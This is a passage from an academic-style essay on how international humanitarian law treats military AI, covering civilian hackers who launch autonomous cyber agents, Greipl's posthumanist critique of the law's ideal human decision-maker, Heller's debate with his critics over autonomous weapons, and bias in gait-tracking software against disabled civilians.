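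The third hacker's act is many steps from the harm. It is also not clearly part of a coordinated operation, because nobody has planned the later stages and no other person carries them out. The test would therefore place the hacker with weapons producers, who keep their protection, even though the hacker has launched an attack on a chosen enemy. The time limit, under which civilians lose protection only while they participate, also fails because it is hard to say when this hacker's participation ends if the agents work for three days while the hacker does nothing.

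The guidance treats laying a mine as direct participation even if the mine explodes months later, and a defender of the existing test could cite this in its support. Saito and colleagues reply that the person who lays a mine has already fixed how it will select its victim, whereas the agents work out for themselves how to cause harm. They propose a five-level scale to measure this difference. At the first level, the person specifies the target, the method and every step. At the fifth, the person states only a goal, and the system chooses the rest. They think the test works well at the first two levels, becomes contested at the next two and fails at the fifth.

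They place the third hacker at the fifth level of this scale, but this hacker named the company to attack. That seems closer to their fourth level, where a person sets the scope and the system picks targets within it. The test may therefore fit this case better than they suggest. A lawyer could treat launching agents against a named military target as the start of one operation, much as launching a searching munition can count as one attack. Their argument is stronger for a hacker who asks only for disruption of the enemy's fuel supply.

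Saito and colleagues limit their conclusion to civilians who use autonomous cyber systems, and they say that nobody has yet documented civilian hackers deploying such systems in the war in Ukraine. Loosening the test for direct participation would also endanger more people, including some whom the enemy had wrongly identified, because civilians who count as direct participants may lawfully be killed. A state can still arrest and prosecute civilians for hacking even if they remain protected from attack.

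The civilian developer in the clinic case would normally keep protection from attack while writing a general targeting program, because that work resembles weapons production. But if the developer worked at a headquarters near the front and adjusted the program for one planned strike, that work could be an integral part of the operation. The enemy might then lawfully attack the developer during that work, even though no court could convict the developer of a war crime if the strike hit a clinic by mistake.

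## The human decision-maker assumed by the law

The test for direct participation fits a gunner better than a group of AI agents because lawyers developed it with human decisions in mind. The rules of attack also assume a human decision-maker. In the doctoral thesis she defended in Geneva in June 2025, Anna Greipl traces the long deadlock over the human role in military AI to the kind of human these lawyers imagined. The thesis is under embargo until July 2028, but she has explained its argument in an abstract, an interview and several blog posts.

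### The honourable soldier and his tools

In her post for the Lieber Institute, Greipl starts by noting that the treaties contain little about the people who make decisions. She cites the phrase "those who plan or decide upon an attack" in Article 57 as one of the few clear references to a human decision-maker. The article gives these people duties but does not describe them, so experts have filled in the description. Greipl calls the resulting figure "the Human", with a capital H to show that she means an ideal the law holds people to rather than an actual officer.

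In her interview with the Geneva Graduate Institute, she describes this figure as rational and autonomous, an inheritance from the Enlightenment. She says experts typically imagine a man with a "gentlemanly masculinity", who is brave enough for combat but also honourable, disciplined and restrained. Older texts support her description. The Lieber Code, which the Union army adopted in 1863 during the American Civil War, declared that men who fight each other in public war "do not cease on this account to be moral beings". The US Department of Defense still lists honour among the principles of the law of war.

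Greipl finds that the law assumes this person reasons objectively, without emotion or bias, and keeps control of his equipment, as the instrumental view also assumes. According to Greipl, lawyers find this control so natural because someone whose judgement does not depend on his surroundings can use a tool without being affected by it.

Officers who decide with the help of AI do not fit the decision-maker the law assumes. Their judgement depends on choices that engineers made years earlier, and the screen influences what they notice. Lawyers nevertheless keep looking for the point at which the officer was in full control. Greipl thinks this is why nearly everyone accepts "meaningful human control" as essential while it remains unclear what the term means in practice.

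If the ideal decision-maker is neutral and unemotional, a software company can claim that its product decides better than a human. Greipl reports that influential AI scientists and business leaders argue this way, and that armed forces seem eager to believe them. Lawyers who praise cool rationality may therefore be helping to justify the machines that some of them want to restrict.

This explains the scholarly debate better than the diplomatic one. Russia and the United States had military reasons to resist a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, and they would probably still have them even if lawyers adopted a different view of the human being. IHL also does not rely on soldiers resembling the ideal. Additional Protocol I requires states to teach soldiers the rules, provide commanders with legal advisers and make commanders stop violations. These requirements would make little sense if states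 had expected every soldier to be calm and honourable.

Greipl's criticism is more convincing in a narrower form. The traditional safeguards mostly protect civilians from soldiers who are ignorant, frightened or angry. They offer much less protection from a calm, well-trained officer who makes a mistake because of how a program presented the evidence.

### A different account of the human

Greipl's alternative comes from critical posthumanism, which questions the idea of the human being that European thinkers presented as neutral and universal. Critical posthumanists argue that this supposedly universal human was modelled on a rational man, and that people who differed from the model tended to count for less. Similarly, car manufacturers for decades relied mainly on crash-test dummies based on an average man and treated the results as valid for everyone. Despite its name, critical posthumanism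 does not look forward to a world without people, and it differs from transhumanism, whose supporters want to enhance people with technology.

Critical posthumanists also think that relations with other people, animals and machines help make people who they are. They doubt that people exist first and enter into those relations later. For example, a person who has used a navigation app for ten years may know a city differently from someone who learned it with a paper map, so it is hard to say exactly where the app user's own sense of direction ends.

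Matilda Arvidsson applied these ideas to targeting in *Targeting, Gender, and International Posthumanitarian Law and Practice* (2018), some years before Greipl finished her thesis. She draws on feminist theory, especially the work of the philosopher Rosi Braidotti, to ask who the human in IHL is. In *Posthuman Feminism as a Theoretical and Methodological Approach to International Law*, she argues that posthuman theory should also give legal scholars a method, and uses AI in warfare as her main example. Emily Jones, another international lawyer working with posthuman feminism, has criticised the debate on autonomous weapons for separating human and machine decisions too sharply. In her view, it neglects the many systems in which people and machines already make life-and-death decisions together.

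Greipl wants to "re-narrate" the Human. She treats IHL as a body of meaning that experts keep building through the stories they tell about it, so they could change how they apply a rule without changing its wording. In the new story, the decision-maker has emotions and depends on other people and on technology. Responsible use of AI would then begin when a ministry chooses which system to fund, and continue through development, use and evaluation afterwards.

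The new story would also change the question lawyers ask. In the Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Systems and Humans in Military Decision-Making* (2024), Greipl argues for asking how people can best uphold the law when they work with AI, rather than whether AI would comply with IHL better or worse than people. Her question is better for decision support, where nobody proposes to remove the officer. But some decisions still require the comparison. A navy choosing between a human gunner and an automatic gun, for example, needs to know which is more likely to hit a fishing boat.

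She also thinks technology could improve people's judgement instead of replacing it. One of her examples is research on non-invasive systems that help people recognise and manage their emotions. Such a device might alert an officer that her pulse has been high since a colleague died that morning. The alert might give her a reason to ask someone else to check the target file.

Part of Greipl's position fits awkwardly with posthumanism. She wants to build the law on faith in human moral capacities and trusts that ethical conduct "originates within humans themselves", as a traditional humanist could. If technology shapes people as deeply as she argues, it may also shape those capacities, so trusting them is not enough to protect anyone. Greipl accepts that the ideal is aspirational, but she fears that lawyers who give it up will welcome technology that erodes people's ability to decide.

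### When software misreads a disabled civilian

Greipl's most concrete example is software that tracks how people walk or behave to identify possible threats. A civilian with a disability may walk differently, use a crutch or react in ways that the training data do not include, and the software may flag them as a threat. The output does not formally classify anyone under IHL, but an officer who sees it may do so, especially if the officer already finds the person's movements suspicious.

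A test could easily miss the problem. Suppose a town has 10,000 civilians, of whom 200 walk in a way that was rare in the training data. The software wrongly flags 60 of these 200 (30 per cent) and 98 of the other 9,800 (1 per cent). The overall false-alarm rate is about 1.6 per cent, which might look acceptable. But the 200 are 30 times as likely as the others to be flagged, and they account for 38 per cent of the false alarms although they are only 2 per cent of the civilians.

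War makes this worse. If fighting injures another 400 of the town's civilians and changes how they walk, false alarms rise from 158 to 274, and about two thirds of them now concern people with an unusual gait. The same software has become less accurate because the war has changed the bodies of the people it observes, including people whom the attacker may have injured.

The disabled civilian has the same legal protection as any other civilian, but in practice that protection depends partly on whether the people who collected the data thought of someone who walks like that. They may have left such people out without any prejudice, simply by filming the walkers who were easiest to find. Greipl argues that a supposedly neutral idea of a normal human being is built into the system, and that people who do not match it bear most of the risk.

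A soldier at a checkpoint can make the same mistake, but can also call out, wait and watch what the person does next, although fear may prevent this. Software can repeat the error at every camera in the town, and an officer looking at a list of flagged people may never learn that they had anything in common.

Finding a remedy doesn't require posthumanism. Testers could report error rates separately for people who use crutches, wheelchairs or artificial legs, and a weapons review authority could refuse approval if one group's rate was much higher. SIPRI's *Integrating Gender Perspectives into IHL* (2023) takes a similar approach to other groups. It warns that data-driven targeting can amplify biases about race and gender, and recommends examining how gender combines with factors such as ethnicity and economic status. Just Security's *Embedding Gender in International Humanitarian Law* adds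 that the use of AI in targeting has remained resistant to insights about gender. A posthumanist could reply that testers can check only the groups they think of, and that routinely asking who is missing from the "normal" human will reveal more of them. This is a reasonable argument for using the theory to find problems.

### Heller's case against the idealised soldier

Like Greipl, Kevin Jon Heller thinks the debate depends on an imaginary human being, but he draws a very different conclusion. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023) says that opponents of autonomous weapons compare them with a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, controls his negative emotions and reliably does what he has decided to do. Decades of psychological research suggest that no such soldier exists. Real soldiers stereotype people, look for evidence that confirms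 what they already believe and make worse decisions when they are tired or afraid. Heller predicts that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with IHL better than soldiers ever have.

Heller criticizes, among others, Christof Heyns, the former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings. Heyns (2017) argued that the rights to life and dignity would forbid fully autonomous weapons even if they clearly surpassed human targeting and could save many lives. Heller considers it ethically problematic to reject a weapon that would kill fewer civilians. His objection is serious, because anyone who accepts Heyns's view has to be able to defend it to the families of people whom the more accurate weapon would have spared.

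Like the ICRC, Heller attributes the decision to kill to people, not the weapon. He therefore accepts the view of technology as an instrument and disputes only the flattering view of the people who use it. Greipl rejects both views.

Heller (2025) makes the standard explicit in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. A state may use an autonomous weapon in a particular combat situation only if it can show that the weapon complies with IHL there at least as well as human soldiers. He thinks weapons may meet this standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in a crowded city. He would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification". The weakness of this standard is that the state that wants the weapon will usually judge the evidence itself, as in a weapons review.

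Heller believes that machines can meet the standard because IHL mostly follows what he calls a "machine logic". The law uses paired categories such as combatant and civilian, and generally lets soldiers rely on what they can see. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target even if he has no wish to fight. One who secretly wants to surrender remains a target until he raises his hands or shows a white flag. Heller thinks soldiers could not follow the law if it required them to read minds, since people are bad at that. He accepts that some cases of direct participation in hostilities need human judgement, and gives the example of two boys playing with toy guns.

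He is right about soldiers in uniform. But the disabled civilian shows a limit of relying on what is visible, because the same movement can mean different things when different people make it. A soldier with two injured arms cannot raise his hands, and a deaf person will not stop when someone shouts. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I protects anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, without prescribing a gesture. It also protects people whose wounds leave them unable to defend themselves. Someone therefore has to work out what an unusual movement means, which is harder than matching it to a familiar one.

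### The reply to Heller

The *Harvard National Security Journal* published Heller's article and later published two replies and his response to them. In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, Schwarz and Renic (2025) deny that critics of autonomous weapons think soldiers are good. They argue that flawed people made a flawed law for other flawed people, and that machines do not belong in it because they cannot understand vulnerability or what a violent death means. Even a soldier who fires into a wood without knowing who is hiding there understands that he may kill someone.

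Schwarz and Renic then turn Heller's charge against him. They say he compares real soldiers with an ideal machine, which sees accurately, reasons well and has no destructive emotions. These are nearly the same qualities that he accused his opponents of attributing to people. Some of his evidence supports their criticism. He cited a company's claim of 94.78 per cent accuracy in recognising objects, and a promotional video for a scanner that detects concealed weapons with nearly 95 per cent certainty. The manufacturer designed the scanner for places such as shopping malls and hotels, where there is no shelling or camouflage.

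They also want to judge military AI by how armed forces use it. They cite a report that people who approve targets proposed by Maven may sign off on as many as 80 an hour, or one every 45 seconds. This is good evidence about the pace of work, but it doesn't settle the argument with Heller. A person still approved each target, so Heller could say the example shows how little human approval may contribute.

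Heller concedes that companies' claims deserve suspicion and that nobody knows how fast the technology will improve. He replies that poor training data are a problem for soldiers too. Armies cannot prepare recruits for every situation, and they cannot ethically expose them to a realistic fear of death. A machine can practise for longer and does not need to learn to cope with fear. This is an advantage, but extra practice helps only if it includes the right cases. If nobody in a simulated town uses crutches, the software will not learn to recognise a person on crutches there, however many patrols it practises.

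Heller adds that his view could be shown to be wrong, whereas his critics simply assume that people are superior. The contrast is less clear than he suggests. His general prediction has no deadline, so no number of failures would disprove it, although a particular weapon could fail his test in a particular situation. Moreover, Heyns objected to autonomous killing on principle, so he did not have to show that machines would miss, just as people who oppose torture on principle do not have to show that it produces bad intelligence.

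In the other reply, Bo objects to comparing people with machines at all, because they increasingly work together. She mentions what Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke call "Minotaur warfighting", in which AI would direct groups of soldiers and supply much of the judgement. The Minotaur had a bull's head on a human body, so the name reverses the more familiar "centaur", in which a person directs machines.

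Heller accepts that states will often combine the two, but asks whether the combination harms fewer civilians. He concludes that people should be in the loop if the weapon cannot be trusted and out of it otherwise. But weapons cannot be sorted so neatly. A system may be right in 98 cases out of 100 and wrong in two that any resident of the street would recognise as mistakes. The person checking it has to know when to distrust it, even though it is usually right.

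### Does emotion protect civilians?

Greipl observes that writers on military AI tend to treat human emotions as either "angelic" or "beastly". *AI, war and (in)humanity* (2025), a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, takes the angelic view and calls emotions indispensable for effective and flexible moral reasoning. It would limit AI to supporting human decisions, as a technological means for strictly human ends. This changes the instrumental view from a description of technology into a demand about how people should use it.

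Heller gives three reasons not to rely on compassion. He thinks it is irrelevant to compliance, since a soldier can obey every rule of IHL without it. He also thinks stress and anger do far more harm than compassion does good, and that compassion sometimes leads to bad results. For example, a soldier who spares a lawful target out of pity might leave the enemy free to shell a village the next day.

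Survey evidence links anger to the mistreatment of civilians. Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* recalls that the roboticist Ronald Arkin based his low opinion of soldiers' conduct mainly on a US Army survey of troops in Iraq. In that 2006 survey, soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely as less angry ones to have mistreated civilians. The survey relied on soldiers' own reports and cannot prove that anger caused the mistreatment. It also did not count the times sympathy made a soldier hold back, which are much harder to record because nothing happened.

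Opponents of autonomous weapons answer that the worst crimes do not always require anger. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence Without Moral Restraints* (2026) compares killing by such weapons with the mass murders organised by the Nazi bureaucracy, in which an official filling in a transport list may have felt nothing. It uses the work of the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who studied how ordinary people come to take part in massacres. Kelman thought their moral restraints weaken when superiors authorise the violence, when routine breaks it into small tasks and when the killers stop seeing the victims as human.

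The comparison goes too far if it suggests that an army using autonomous weapons lawfully is doing the same thing as the Nazis, who set out to murder civilians. It is better used to argue that removing rage does not make organised killing humane. But every official in the Nazi bureaucracy was a person capable of compassion, and this did not save the victims. Kelman's work therefore counts against both Heller's confidence in calm killing and his critics' confidence in human presence.

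*Crimes of Dispassion*, by Renic and Schwarz, begins with Claude Eatherly, an American pilot who played a small part in the bombing of Hiroshima and later suffered intense guilt. In 1959 the philosopher Günther Anders wrote to him about the danger that technology would let people take part in terrible acts indirectly and without knowing it, like screws in a machine. Eatherly's case shows that people can feel guilty about even a small and distant role. His guilt came too late to help anyone in Hiroshima, but fear of such guilt might lead someone to refuse the next mission.

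The My Lai massacre of 1968 illustrates both sides of the dispute. American soldiers, some of them angry about recent losses, murdered hundreds of Vietnamese villagers. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, saw the killing, landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers, and got the villagers out. A machine that reliably obeyed IHL would not have taken revenge on the village. But before the attack, officers had told the soldiers that the civilians would have left for market and that anyone still there would be the enemy. A weapon programmed on that assumption would have attacked the villagers even without anger, and it would not have intervened as Thompson did.

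No one can say from such cases whether emotion saves more civilians than it kills. Trabucco and Heller (2022), in *Beyond the Ban*, found that nobody had systematically compared how well autonomous weapons and human soldiers comply with IHL. Such a comparison would have to include restraint, which usually goes unrecorded. Until someone makes it, the cases are most useful for designing procedures. An army can relieve a unit of decisions about attacks when it has just lost several people, and still ensure that someone who can see the target can stop the strike.

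Heller thinks the best objection to autonomous weapons is that democratic governments may find it easier to start wars if fewer soldiers and civilians die in them. Voters' fear of casualties might therefore prevent more deaths than any soldier's compassion. Heller notes that most weapons of the past century have also made wars easier to start, so the objection applies as much to modern warfare in general as to autonomous weapons.

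### Which rule or procedure would change?

Greipl's account would be more useful to a military lawyer if it led to a rule or procedure that the traditional view could not support. In her 2024 post, she quotes several measures from a Geneva Academy and ICRC expert report to which she contributed. States might restrict decision-support systems to certain tasks or contexts, limit systems that keep learning during use, and slow decisions down at certain points so that people can make the assessments IHL requires. Greipl also mentions training users with different interfaces to teach them how screen design affects them.

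These measures are sensible, but the ICRC can recommend all of them and still hold that technology is a tool that people must control. Greipl warns that time limits and similar safeguards are unlikely to be enough, because assumptions enter a system at every stage. Her argument suggests a stricter test before approval, in which a state could measure the software's accuracy and also compare officers' decisions with and without it. If officers approved more attacks on people with an unusual gait when they used the software, the state would have found a fault in how officers and software work together, which might not appear when either is tested alone.

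A traditional lawyer could also adopt that test to find out whether people really are in control. Greipl's published interview and posts contain no rule that only a posthumanist could defend, and nobody outside her examining committee can easily check whether the thesis does. The practical difference is therefore that lawyers who expect tools to affect their users will look for the effect earlier and are less likely to accept an officer's signature as proof of control.

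### Does shared agency weaken accountability?

If agency belongs to a network of people and machines, a defendant might argue that the network carried out the attack. Bo fears that responsibility could become so diffuse that it effectively disappears. She also asks whether an unlawful attack that results from a system failure still counts as the user's act, a question the legal scholar Paola Gaeta has examined. Without an act by the user, a prosecutor cannot establish a war crime in the ordinary way.

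People keep their legal duties when they share influence over a decision, as a surgeon does when relying on a nurse and a scanner. Bo points out that people can control a system at many points in its life, including when programmers build it. A state could name the person responsible at each point before anyone uses the system. The programmer who chose the training data would then have to answer for groups of people missing from it, and the officer for ignoring a warning.

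If a state does this, recognising shared agency will expose more people to investigation, whereas merely declaring that agency is shared gives everyone involved an excuse. Posthumanist theory helps to identify the contributors, but it does not determine what duty each of them owed to the victims.

### Protecting people when people no longer decide alone

A person does not have to make decisions to deserve protection. IHL protects newborn babies and unconscious soldiers, and Additional Protocol I also protects the natural environment. Lawyers could therefore change their account of who makes military decisions without changing whom the law protects. Greipl wants to keep IHL's humanitarian ideals and include people left out of the old ideal.

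The principle of humanity can guide the use of AI in this way. No treaty defines the principle, and lawyers dispute its legal force, as they do that of the Martens clause, but it directs attention to the people an attack would harm. An army could use AI to notice that refugees have entered a target area, to recognise the emblem on an ambulance or to find a safe route for a family it has warned to leave. IHL requires such warnings to be effective. A program that sends a text message and calculates a twenty-minute walk has not effectively warned someone who is blind or cannot walk, so software meant to save lives can neglect unusual bodies in the same way.

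Critics sometimes use the term "digital dehumanisation" for the reduction of people to data that others then use to make decisions about them. Such data can also protect people, since an accurate count of those in a building may lead an officer to call off an attack. The harm comes when officers treat a count or a score as all there is to know. An officer should therefore be able to consider other information about the person, and should have to do so when the evidence is unclear.

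This answer would not have satisfied Heyns. He thought protecting human dignity required a human to decide whether to kill, so even an accurate machine would wrong its victim. If he was right, protection cannot remain fully centred on human beings once machines make that decision. Heller would reply that a civilian who survives because of a machine has received the protection that matters. Both can appeal to the principle of humanity, but it is unclear whether the principle protects people only from suffering and death or also from being killed without a human decision. No court has settled this question, and Greipl's account, as published so far, does not answer it.
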